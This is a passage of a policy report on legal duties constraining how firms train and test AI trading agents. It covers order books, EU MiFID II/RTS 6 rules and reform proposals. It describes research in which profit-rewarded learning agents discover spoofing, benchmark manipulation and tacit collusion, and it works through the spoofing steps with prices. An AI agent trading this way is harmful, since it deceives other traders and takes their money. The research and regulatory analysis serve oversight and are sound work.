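# Duties on firms to constrain the objectives, actions and training of AI trading agents

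## How a trading agent learns, and what a design duty would constrain

A trading agent is software that chooses and sends orders to a financial market by itself, following either a policy it has learned or the output of a language model. Computers have traded for decades, but in older systems a programmer writes the rules, and anyone can read them to see why the program bought or sold. A learning agent forms its rules from experience of what earns money. Some profitable strategies are illegal, and an agent can arrive at one that nobody programmed or asked for.

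The law can impose outcome liability, which is legal responsibility for what a trading agent did in the market, however it was built. It can also impose a design duty, which is a legal obligation on how a firm builds, trains and tests the agent, owed before any harm occurs. The design duty falls on the deployer, the firm that puts the agent into a live market, even if another firm built it. The misconduct most at issue is spoofing and tacit collusion, both of which depend on how the order book works.

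### The order book

For each share it lists, an exchange keeps a record of the buy and sell orders that nobody has yet filled, sorted by price. This is the order book. A very small one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 600 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 700 |

Traders call the buy orders bids and the sell orders offers. The best bid is $10.00, the best offer is $10.02, and the two-cent gap between them is the spread.

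A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. In the book above, no seller would match a limit order to buy 200 shares at $10.01, so it would rest in the book and become the new best bid. A market order accepts whatever prices are available. A market order to buy 500 shares would take 400 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03, for an average of $10.022.

A trader can cancel a resting order until another trader fills it, usually at little or no cost. Traders cancel orders constantly and for good reasons. For example, a firm that quotes prices to anyone who wants to trade has to withdraw its quotes when news arrives, or it will trade at outdated prices.

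Other traders watch the order book for hints about where the price is going. A long queue of bids suggests that many people want to buy, and some programs buy on that signal alone.

### A spoof in prices and shares

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, programmed a spoofer for a simulated market, a software market populated by artificial traders. Its strategy has five steps, which run as follows with the numbers of the book above:

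1. The spoofer sends a market order and buys the 400 shares on offer at $10.02, paying $4,008.
2. It posts bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99, one cent under the best bid. The bids in the book now add up to 6,500 shares instead of 1,500, against 600 shares for sale.
3. Other traders take this for demand. They buy the 600 shares at $10.03 and raise their own bids, until the best bid stands at $10.06 for 500 shares.
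4. While the price climbs, the spoofer keeps cancelling its large bids and reposting them just under the best bid. There they still swell the total, but other bids stand ahead of them and fill first.
5. The spoofer sells its 400 shares at $10.06, receives $4,024, and cancels the 5,000-share bids.

The profit is $16 before fees. If the spoofer had sold right after buying, it would have received $10.00 a share and lost $8. Once the large bids disappear, the price tends to fall back, and the traders who bought on the way up lose money. The spoofer also risks a big seller arriving during the fourth step and filling its bids, which would leave it with thousands of shares it didn't want.

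Each of these messages is lawful on its own, and an honest trader who changed her mind could send several of them in the same order. The sequence is a spoof because of its pattern and, under the legal definitions, the intent behind the bids.

### Tacit collusion between two market makers

A market maker is a firm that quotes a bid and an offer at the same time and earns the spread between them. Suppose two market makers quote prices for the same stock, the public buys 100,000 shares and sells 100,000 each day, and each matched purchase and sale costs a market maker one cent to handle. The public trades with whichever firm quotes the narrower spread, and the firms split the business when their spreads are equal.

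If both quote a spread of four cents, each handles 50,000 pairs at a margin of three cents and makes $1,500 a day. One of them could cut to three cents, take all the business, and make $2,000 that day. But if its rival cuts to two cents the next day and both stay there, each makes only $500 a day. Competition would not push the spread below two cents, because a spread of one cent only covers costs.

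So the cut gains $500 once and loses $1,000 on every later day. Two firms that both foresee this can leave the spread at four cents for years without communicating. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep joint profits above the competitive level without any agreement. The public pays the extra two cents. A lawyer would find no agreement, and each firm can truthfully say that it set its own prices.

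### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The training loop has the same parts whether the agent plays a game or trades shares. The agent in Byrd's experiments is a convenient example because it is so simple.

At each step the agent receives an observation. For Byrd's agent, this is the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders in the book, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. The agent then picks from its action space, the set of actions open to it, which here has six: buy at once at the available price, post a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel all open orders, cancel and repost the bid, or do nothing. A reward function turns the result into a number, here the dollar gain or loss when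 the agent sells its holding, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The policy is the learned rule that maps each observation to an action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

Most actions earn nothing at the moment the agent takes them, so the agent needs some way to credit a bid now for a profit later. Byrd uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate, written Q, for every pairing of a situation with an action:

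Q(situation, action) = reward now + γ × expected value of the situation that follows

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The $16 from the spoof above arrives three steps after the agent posts its large bids. With γ at 0.99 per step, that $16 is worth 16 × 0.99³, or about $15.52, at the time of posting, compared with minus $8 for selling at once.

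The agent starts with no estimates of what each action is worth, and tries actions more or less at random. The first time it sells after a rise, its estimate for selling in that situation goes up. On later passes, the estimates also rise for the waiting that preceded the sale, and then for the bids that preceded the waiting. As the estimates settle, the agent chooses the high-valued actions more often. After enough repetitions, it posts large bids whenever it holds shares and cancels them after it sells.

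The agent can learn to spoof through this process without anyone intending it. The reward function includes dollars and message charges but no term for what other traders believe. The agent only has to learn that prices tend to rise after it posts big bids, and it can do so without any representation of deceiving other traders.

The discount factor also affects whether collusion is profitable. In the example of the two market makers, with one step per day and a rival that retaliates, keeping the four-cent spread is worth more than undercutting whenever γ exceeds one third. An agent that counted only today's profit would undercut. Experiments are needed to show whether two agents trained separately would learn to keep the wide spread.

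Byrd ran the experiment for spoofing by putting an agent rewarded only for profit into a simulated market. The market also held 500 traders that bid more or less at random around a private valuation, 500 that traded on the gap between the market price and their own estimate of value, and 10 fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this with different order sizes. Its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000, depending on the size of the bids it could post, and most of the money came from the fast traders. A detector, a model that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles a prohibited pattern, gave the agent an average of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy Byrd wrote by hand to spoof scored 0.842, and one he wrote to trade honestly scored zero and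 earned $517.

He also trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. Without resting bids and cancellations, it could not spoof. Its detector score was almost zero, and it earned about $405.

The result is good evidence that a profit reward can be enough to produce a spoof, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen on a real exchange. Byrd had checked beforehand that the agent's six actions sufficed for a spoof, and the ten fast traders never stopped being fooled by it, whereas human-run firms presumably would after heavy losses. The detector had also learned to recognize spoofing from Byrd's own programmed spoofer in the same simulator. The agent also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders filled its bids before it could withdraw them.

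### Agent trading in late 2026

Few professional desks give an agent that much freedom. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that banks and dealers mostly embed learning models as modules inside larger trading systems that people supervise. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that institutional traders expect to keep their work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

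Investment funds use AI widely, but mostly to support trading decisions rather than make them. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* cites a February survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of asset managers said AI was part of the investment process in at least one of their strategies. It also describes an exception, an exchange-traded fund launched in the summer by Ai Funds, whose chief executive says the firm's AI makes the investment decisions.

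Retail brokers have moved faster. Robinhood, a large American broker, began letting customers' AI agents trade on 27 May, PYMNTS reported in *Robinhood Lets Customers Use AI Agents for Trades and Card Payments* (2026). At first, customers had to connect an outside agent. In late September the company built agents into its own app for millions of users, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). By then, according to company figures in TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were making nearly 30 million tool queries a day. A tool query is a call to a piece of software, not necessarily a trade order.

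The sums are still small. Robinhood said on its 27 October earnings call that customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that the whole platform held $396 billion for 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September. Agents therefore managed well under 0.1% of the money, for roughly one customer in 190.

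The share may be much larger at some competitors. Moomoo, a trading platform, opened to agents in April. Its American chief executive estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year, though he was forecasting the success of his own product. Robinhood also plans a feature named Loops that will run a customer's standing strategies in the background and trade when set conditions arise, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

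Unlike Byrd's, these retail agents are language models that a customer instructs in ordinary words. Neither the customer nor the broker trained the model, so a duty aimed at the reward function would have to apply to the company that did.

### What a design duty would reach

Byrd closes with a proposal of the kind at issue. Regulators, he suggests, could recommend or require that firms equip their agents with a set of detectors for disruptive conduct, as a good-faith effort to find and reduce it. More generally, a design duty could attach to four parts of the work:

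- the reward, for instance by requiring the firm to subtract an amount whenever a detector scores the agent's orders as a likely spoof;
- the actions, for instance by capping the size of resting orders or limiting how soon the agent may cancel them;
- the training market, since Byrd's agent learned its tactic from ten artificial traders that it could fool, and in a market without them the tactic would presumably have earned little;
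- the testing, for instance by requiring the firm to place the finished agent among such traders on purpose and record whether it exploits them.

Each of these raises the same three questions. The first is whether a rule-maker can specify the duty precisely enough that an engineer could build to it and two engineers would agree on whether a given agent complies. "Do not reward spoofing" fails this test until somebody defines a spoof in terms of orders and times. The second is whether someone outside the firm can verify compliance from code, records or tests. The third is whether an authority can enforce the duty, which means finding a breach, tying it to a particular firm, and imposing a consequence that outweighs the profit.

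The answers can differ for a single rule. A cap on the size of resting orders is easy to write down, and a supervisor could check it against the exchange's records and fine the firm for each breach. But it would also stop honest investors from posting large orders, and an agent could still build a false queue of 5,000 shares from fifty bids for 100 shares each.

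## What present rules already require, and what the proposals would add

Firms that trade by computer must already take many precautions. The European Union's rules are the most detailed and cover testing, limits on orders and a way to switch the system off. They do not govern what a firm may reward an agent for or which market the agent may train in. Three academic proposals would go further, though only one deals with the reward directly.

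### The European Union's rules

The main law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, or MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. It treats trading as algorithmic when a computer sets some parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention.

Article 17 requires a firm that trades this way to have resilient systems that keep within suitable limits and do not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also ensure that nobody can use the systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation, the EU law against manipulation. It must notify its supervisor and the trading venues it uses, and the supervisor may then ask how its strategies work, which limits apply and how the firm tested them.

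Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, turns these duties into working requirements. The articles that matter most to a deployer are these:

| Article | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Employ compliance staff with at least a general understanding of how its algorithms operate |
| 4 | Remain fully responsible for trading software that it buys or outsources |
| 5 | Set a method for developing and testing algorithms, and have a designated person authorise each deployment |
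| 6 | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the venue's systems |
| 7 | Test in an environment separate from live trading |
| 8 | Set limits before deployment on instruments, orders, positions and venues |
| 9 | Review and validate its systems, algorithms and strategies every year, and write a report |
| 10 | Stress-test its systems at twice the peak message and trading volumes of the past six months |
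| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at once (the "kill" function) |
| 13 | Run automated surveillance of its own trading for signs of manipulation |
| 15 | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume, message numbers or repeated execution |
| 16 | Monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |

On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors on how to apply these articles. It is not binding, and a firm that departs from it does not have to explain why. ESMA (2026) interprets the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. If an algorithm chose the price or size of an order, the rules apply even if a trader approves each order. The rules do not cover software that only alerts a person to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not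 algorithmic either.

Under European law, a firm that trades with someone else's algorithm is already fully responsible for compliance. ESMA expects the firm's contract with the supplier to give it access to data and test records, and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The power to suspend a model is much less than the power to retrain it with a different reward. A broker that offers clients direct electronic access to a venue must also apply its own controls to their orders, whatever controls the clients have.

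The briefing also tries to define a single strategy, since a firm must test each strategy separately. Without a common definition, a firm could treat its trading in many instruments as one strategy, or claim to run thousands. ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour. For a learning agent, the reward function is the most exact statement of its objective. But ESMA's examples of objectives are broad labels such as market making and arbitrage, and a firm could name one without disclosing what it rewards the agent for.

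### How a spoofing agent would fare under them

If a European firm had trained the spoofer from the earlier example, which bought 400 shares and then posted sham bids for 5,000 more, the agent's orders would first have to pass the pre-trade controls of Article 15. These checks run outside the agent and reject orders over set limits before they reach the venue.

A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price, so it would not reject false bids one cent below the best bid. A value limit would have to be under $49,950 to stop 5,000 shares at $9.99, but a professional firm would often need to send honest orders of that size. As the best bid climbs from $10.00 to $10.06, the agent cancels and reposts perhaps six times. Those dozen messages are far too few to reach a limit meant for a system that floods the exchange. The control on repeated execution disables a strategy after a number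 of uses set by the firm, so it might eventually stop the agent, but only after that many successful spoofs.

These controls let the spoof through because they are meant to prevent erroneous orders. ESMA describes their aim that way in its guidance, which it wrote after a review of firms' practice that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. The spoofer's bids are not errors, because their size and price suit the agent's objective.

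The briefing addresses one kind of evasion, in which a firm slices a large order into small ones. ESMA expects the limits to apply to the original order as well as to the slices. This would help against a false queue built from fifty bids for 100 shares if they came from a single order for 5,000, but an agent that decides on each bid separately has no original order for the firm to check.

The testing duties come closer. Article 5 of RTS 6 requires the firm's testing method to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, complies with the venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Venues prohibit manipulation, so a spoofing agent would fail this standard if the test revealed the spoof. But the firm chooses the test. It might replay a recording of yesterday's orders, in which nobody can react to the agent's false bids. The price then doesn't rise in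 response, and the agent may appear harmless. RTS 6 doesn't require artificial traders that respond to the agent, or any attempt to provoke misconduct. The Article 10 stress test measures whether the firm's computers can handle high volumes of messages and trades.

The word "unintended" also weakens the test, because a firm that recorded its intention as "earn a profit within these risk limits" could claim that the spoofer behaves as intended. To apply the test strictly, someone would first have to write down which profitable behaviour the firm does not want.

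Surveillance under Article 13 is the only control in RTS 6 specifically about manipulation. It examines what the agent has already done in the live market, so other traders may have lost money before the first alert. It would also do little about the two market makers who each keep a four-cent spread, because each firm monitors its own orders and would see only ordinary quotes.

### Whether any present duty reaches the reward or the training

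RTS 6 regulates orders, systems, tests and staff. It dates from 2017, and ESMA acknowledges that neither it nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI. However, five parts of the rules and guidance come close to regulating how an agent learns.

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to prevent their trading systems from being used in ways that contravene the Market Abuse Regulation. A supervisor could argue that a firm breaches this duty by training an agent on profit alone in a market where spoofing is profitable. However, the duty sets a required result without specifying how engineers should build the agent to achieve it.

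Supervisors can already request information from firms, and this power is probably broad enough to let them demand to see a reward function. But if the function did not penalize manipulation, the supervisor would have no rule on the content of rewards to enforce.

ESMA's 2026 briefing adds that a firm should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. Training can therefore affect when a firm must test, but the briefing does not restrict how the firm trains.

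Under the briefing, firms should also take account of the risks of signals from more advanced techniques, including reinforcement learning, when they design pre-trade limits, according to a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. A firm with a learning agent might therefore need tighter limits than one with a fixed program, but the limits would still apply to the orders.

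ESMA also recommends that supervisors check how firms' annual self-assessments deal with AI, and says that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. The firm's risk managers are primarily responsible for the assessment, and its senior management approves it. The assessment tells a supervisor what the firm believes about its agent. A firm using Byrd's agent might have believed that the agent had found a good way to buy shares cheaply.

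### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange, including those that pass on clients' orders. Such a firm must have controls that reject duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear erroneous in price or size. The firm must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A fund that trains an agent and trades through a broker is therefore subject to the broker's limits, but the rule does not require the fund to have such controls itself.

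The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, adopted electronic trading risk principles in 2020 that apply to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and must promptly report significant disruptions. Each exchange decides what to require of its members. The CFTC adopted the principles after abandoning Regulation AT, an earlier proposal that would have imposed duties on trading firms themselves.

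The closest American rule to a duty on design is a registration requirement for designers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires staff primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy in shares to register as securities traders, which involves an examination. Its 2015 guidance also recommends code testing and review. A registered designer of a trading agent should therefore know that spoofing is illegal, but no rule specifies how she must address it in the reward function.

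The United Kingdom carried RTS 6 into domestic law when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook repeats the core duties of Article 17. The FCA reviewed firms' algorithmic trading controls in 2025. British rules also attach responsibility to individuals. Every year, a firm must certify that whoever approves the deployment of a trading algorithm is fit for the job. This could make a future design duty easier to enforce, since a named person would have signed off on each agent.

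### Why the EU AI Act leaves trading out

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates how developers build certain systems. It bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for others, and leaves the rest unregulated. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use. A trading system that deals directly with the public may have to disclose that it is an AI, but this does not affect how it trades.

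The reason is the kind of harm the Act addresses. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, border control and scoring people's credit. Errors in these uses can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Spoofing takes money from other traders, many of them firms, so it fits this scheme poorly.

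ESMA notes that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The European Commission can add a use by itself only if it belongs to an area already in the annex and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already there. Adding securities trading would probably take new legislation.

If trading were on the list, the Act would in some respects demand more than MiFID II does. The provider of a high-risk system (whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service) must keep technical documentation of the system's main design choices, including what it is designed to optimise for, which for a trading agent is the reward function. The provider must also meet quality standards for training data, keep automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and control feedback loops if the system keeps learning once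 in use.

The Act would still be poorly suited to preventing spoofing. Providers must analyse risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a complete analysis could omit manipulation. The data rules are written for a fixed dataset, whereas an agent like Byrd's generates its own training data by trading in a simulator. Providers also assess their own conformity for most uses in Annex III, much as trading firms do under RTS 6.

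In his University of Hamburg doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) therefore proposes separate rules on trading, inspired by the Act. He would abandon technology neutrality, the principle that the law treats all trading software alike whatever technique it uses. Requirements would instead be stricter for riskier systems and apply throughout a system's life.

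### Three proposals

#### Mandatory detectors

Byrd leaves open whether his proposal would be guidance or a binding rule, saying that regulators could "recommend or mandate" the detectors. Because he asks only for a best-faith effort, a firm that made a serious attempt would presumably comply even if its agent later spoofed.

How much a duty to use detectors would add depends on where the firm has to put them. If they only monitor live orders, a European firm can say that it already has them under Article 13. In Byrd's experiments, the detector influences the agent, either by reducing its reward for a profitable trade or by making suspicious actions less likely. He suggests that regulators encourage or require practices that include such guidance. Only a requirement to use detectors this way would be a duty on the reward or the choice of actions, and regulators would have to state it expressly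 in the rule.

Byrd argues that such a duty is needed because current American law may not cover an agent that spoofs inadvertently. The statute defines spoofing by an intent to cancel, and the CFTC's guidance says that reckless trading does not count. If so, a mandate would be the first rule to apply to inadvertent spoofing by an agent, which makes the best-faith standard look rather lenient.

He acknowledges that detectors can only inhibit behaviour they recognise. If a regulator required detectors without setting a standard of accuracy, a firm could comply by using an inaccurate one.

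#### Mandatory market simulations

*Algorithms put to test* (Raschner, 2021), a European Banking Institute working paper, considers whether the law should control trading algorithms through mandatory market simulations. Its full title ends in a question mark, so the idea is better treated as a policy option than as a draft rule. Mandatory simulations would affect the freedom Article 7 of RTS 6 now gives firms to test in their own environment or in one supplied by a venue or vendor.

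Exchanges already offer simulators. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, citing Raschner, explain in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that firms usually use them to check whether an algorithm works and is compatible with the exchange's systems. A mandatory simulation to test for misconduct would need a simulated market whose traders react to the agent, a rule on what counts as failure, and somebody to run it. Exchanges have the equipment, but Azzutti and colleagues point out that exchanges earn their income from the firms they would be examining and compete with other venues for that income. Such a test might also fail to predict what an agent does in a real market.

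#### Regulation of the whole life cycle

Azzutti and colleagues make the most ambitious but least specific proposal. They wrote for financial regulators and legislators while the AI Act was still a draft. They argue that present rules concentrate on market behaviour and leave each firm to assess its own systems, so supervisors don't know how firms' algorithms reach their decisions.

Under one proposal, regulators would define the additional risks of machine learning in trading, identify the technical properties that produce them, and then decide which of those properties need special rules. The proposal uses an existing scheme to grade each system by its methods, its capabilities and how critical it is. An agent that learns its own strategy by reinforcement learning would presumably rank above a model that only forecasts trading volume.

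The legal consequences would depend on the risk grade. Tools with little or no risk could be exempt. Riskier ones would need testing and certification before use, with further obligations such as human control and renewed validation. The regulator could prohibit systems that posed too great a risk to society. Both developers and users would have duties, so the rules could cover a company that trains a model but never trades. If financial authorities lacked the expertise, they could delegate the work to a new public body or an independent one.

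Pre-approval would be the largest change to European practice. Under RTS 6, a person designated by the firm's own management authorises deployment, whereas pre-approval would let an outsider refuse it. The outsider would need a standard for judging agents, but Azzutti and colleagues observe that finance has no recognised benchmarks for comparing learning methods, and they call for legally binding ones. They also concede that regulators may lack the data to test an agent properly, and that both historical and artificial data can misrepresent real markets.

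The proposal sets no thresholds between its grades and does not specify which properties of a reward function or a training market would be unacceptable. The paper describes its ideas on standardisation as preliminary, and they are not yet specific enough for an engineer to implement. Since its publication, ESMA has adopted part of this approach in guidance, which names retraining as a reason to test again and expects firms to explain their AI but does not provide for an outside approver.

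The table compares the EU's present duties, as the most detailed, with what each proposal would add.

| Part of the work | Present EU duty | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | None specific; the firm must prevent uses contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation | Detectors that reduce the reward for suspicious trades (Byrd) |
| Actions and orders | Pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring, kill function | Detectors that make suspicious actions less likely (Byrd) |
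| Training market | None | None specific; special rules for whichever technical properties create risk (Azzutti and colleagues) |
| Testing | Tests of the firm's choosing in a separate environment; stress test of capacity | Compulsory market simulation, as a policy option (Raschner) |
| Permission to deploy | Sign-off by a person whom the firm's management designates | Certification or pre-approval for riskier systems, and possible bans (Azzutti and colleagues) |
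| Supervision in use | Surveillance for manipulation; annual self-assessment | Human control and renewed validation according to risk (Azzutti and colleagues) |
| Who owes the duty | The firm that trades, even with a bought-in algorithm | Developers as well as users (Azzutti and colleagues) |

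## Finding out which abuses an agent could learn from its training market

No current rule requires a firm to find out which abuses its training market rewards. A design duty would have to start with that step, because an agent can only learn from consequences it encounters in training.

### Replayed and reactive markets

A test that replays recorded orders can miss spoofing, because the recorded traders cannot react to false bids. For the same reason, an agent trained on a replay gains nothing by spoofing. In a reactive market, artificial traders respond to the agent's orders, so false bids can be profitable.

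*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) estimates how the balance between bids and offers affects how often an order at the best price fills on Nasdaq. It calls a book buy-heavy when the best bid holds more than twice as many shares as the best offer. For Cisco shares in April 2023, an offer at the best price filled within five seconds 10.1% of the time when the book was balanced and 17.7% of the time when it was buy-heavy.

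Suppose an agent has 100 Cisco shares to sell and the spread is one cent. It posts an offer at the best price and, if nobody takes it within five seconds, sells at the bid instead. A sale at the offer earns $1 more than a sale at the bid. The agent can also post a large false bid beforehand and cancel it, which takes two extra messages that cost, say, one cent each.

| What the agent does | Chance the offer fills | Expected gain after message costs |
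|---|---|---|
| Posts no false bid | 10.1% | 10.1 cents |
| Posts a false bid in a replay | 10.1% | 8.1 cents |
| Posts a false bid in a reactive market | 17.7% | 15.7 cents |

The false bid loses two cents in the replay and gains more than five in the reactive market. After thousands of repetitions, an agent trained on the recording would drop it and an agent trained among reactive traders would keep it. (The sum leaves out the risk that somebody fills the false bid, which exists in both markets.)

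Firms do not always say which kind of market they use. Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, describes on its technology blog an agent that learns when to buy in a simulator built from historical market data. That description would fit either a pure replay or a simulator with artificial traders, programmed to respond to orders in ways that engineers had estimated from the data. The Cisco fill rates are also historical data, and an engineer could build a market that rewards spoofing using little else.

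A rule would therefore have to depend on whether the other traders react to the agent's orders, not on where the data came from. A firm could check this by running its simulator twice with the same random numbers, once with a large bid that is cancelled after a second and once without it. If the other traders behave identically in both runs, the agent can't learn to mislead them with such bids.

### Early work supplied the manipulation

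*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) was among the first papers to treat spoofing as a reinforcement learning problem. The paper models a trader whose goal is to increase its holdings of two contracts in a rising market. It represents this task as a small grid in which each square is a level of portfolio growth, and one square is blocked because too few people are selling. The trader can place honest or manipulative orders, and a manipulative order can move the blockage to a different square.

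The agent loses one point for most moves and gains one for reaching the target. From one of the squares, the manipulative route took two moves and the honest route four. When the researchers raised the penalty for every manipulative action to 4.53 points, to represent fines, only honest actions remained optimal. Making the manipulation unreliable worked less well, as some manipulative actions were still optimal when the blockage moved only one time in ten.

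The researchers also simulated trading on the closing prices of two American share indexes over periods of 92 days. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and holding the contracts 5.83%. But the recorded closing prices could not have responded to the spoofer, so the extra return presumably reflects the effect that the researchers assigned to manipulation.

This work is now mainly of historical interest. The agent had "manipulate" on its list of actions, and the model fixed what manipulation would achieve. The computer also calculated the best action in each square from the known rules of the grid, without trial and error. In later experiments, including Byrd's, the agent has only ordinary orders and has to combine them into an abuse itself.

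### Moving a benchmark

An agent can learn to manipulate prices without deceiving anybody. Many contracts pay according to a benchmark, such as a share's average price over a day, weighted by trade size. An agent that holds such a contract and also trades the share may profit overall by accepting losses on the share to move the benchmark.

Suppose the agent will receive the benchmark price on 10,000 shares. Other traders exchange 1,000 shares at $10.00, and the agent then buys 500 at an average of $10.06. The benchmark becomes

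(1,000 × $10.00 + 500 × $10.06) ÷ 1,500 = $10.02

The contract pays $200 more than it would have. If the shares then go back to $10.00, the agent loses $30 on the 500 it bought and is $170 ahead overall. The traders who sold to it are $30 better off, and the party on the other side of the contract is $200 worse off.

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes experiments he ran with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They built a simulated order book, with a market maker in some versions, and rewarded an agent for its combined profit from trading and from a contract tied to a benchmark. They trained one agent that chose from a list of actions and another, by a different method, that could choose any value in a range. Both learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark, and both gained more from the contract than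 they lost by trading.

The other traders gained from the manipulator's losses, so they had no reason to report the manipulation unless they held benchmarked contracts themselves. The abstract of the technical paper, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), adds that gains from trading itself fell once the manipulator's own losses were counted. Outsiders with contracts on the opposite side from the manipulator's also lost. Rauterberg's 2025 essay restates these results and argues from them but adds no experiment.

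The background traders in these simulations followed simple rules, called "zero-intelligence" strategies, and did not try to outguess anyone. If a firm removed every trader who reads the order book, this agent would still learn the same abuse, because its incentive came from the contract. A firm looking for hazards therefore has to list every position that counts towards the agent's reward and check whether the agent's own trades can move that position's value.

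### A market maker that spoofs

Cartea and colleagues studied a market maker with no action labelled as spoofing. At each step, it sees how many units it holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, balanced or sell-heavy. It can quote one unit at the best bid or offer, post a large order there and cancel it before the next step, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is

change in wealth − α × (units held)²

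where α (alpha) measures its dislike of holding stock. Holding three units costs nine times as much as holding one, so the market maker is usually trying to get back to zero.

If the market maker holds stock while the book is sell-heavy, its offer is unlikely to fill. Placing a large bid tilts the book the other way and makes an offer at the next step more likely to fill. But somebody may fill the large bid first, leaving the market maker with even more stock. When α is high, this risk outweighs the benefit, and a market maker following the best policy never spoofs to get rid of stock. When α is lower, spoofing can be worth the risk. A wider spread makes spoofing attractive over a larger range of α, because the market maker gains more by selling at the offer instead of the bid.

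The paper proves that if fill rates meet certain conditions, some value of α makes spoofing optimal. Offers must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for bids. Offers must also fill more often than bids in a buy-heavy book and less often than bids in a sell-heavy one. All six stocks tested met these conditions at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. Cisco met them easily. Over five seconds in a buy-heavy book, its offers filled 17.7% of the time and its bids 7.1%.

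The false order need not be large. Microsoft had on average 114 shares at the best bid and 119 at the best offer, so an extra bid for about 125 shares would make the book buy-heavy. For Cisco, the extra bid would have to be for about 2,000 shares.

Sometimes the market maker wants the large order to fill. It then buys at the bid, resells quickly at the offer while the order book is still tilted, and earns the spread. Cartea and colleagues point out that this conduct would not count as spoofing under American commodities law, which requires an intent to cancel the order before execution.

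The main result depends on generous assumptions. The researchers worked out the best policy mathematically instead of training an agent, and assumed that a competent learning algorithm would reach it. They also assumed that at most one unit of the large order can fill, which makes spoofing much less risky for the agent than on an exchange. The fill rates come from books that tilted for any reason, so using them assumes that traders respond the same way to a tilt the agent created.

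In the basic model, a large order always tilts the book. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the result for most stocks held even if the order failed to do so between 20% and 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it held only if the order failed no more than 4% to 20% of the time, depending on the interval. Tilting the book changed fill rates the most, in relative terms, for these two stocks.

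### How much practice an agent needs

Even if manipulation is the best policy in a training market, the agent may never find it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested this for a pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells at the higher price.

In the simulated market, a trade's lasting effect on the price grows much more slowly than its size. A trade 20 times as large has only about 1.35 times the effect. Twenty small purchases therefore raise the price far more than a single sale of the same total lowers it. Each trade also carries a temporary cost that grows with its size, which limits how much the manipulator can profitably sell at once.

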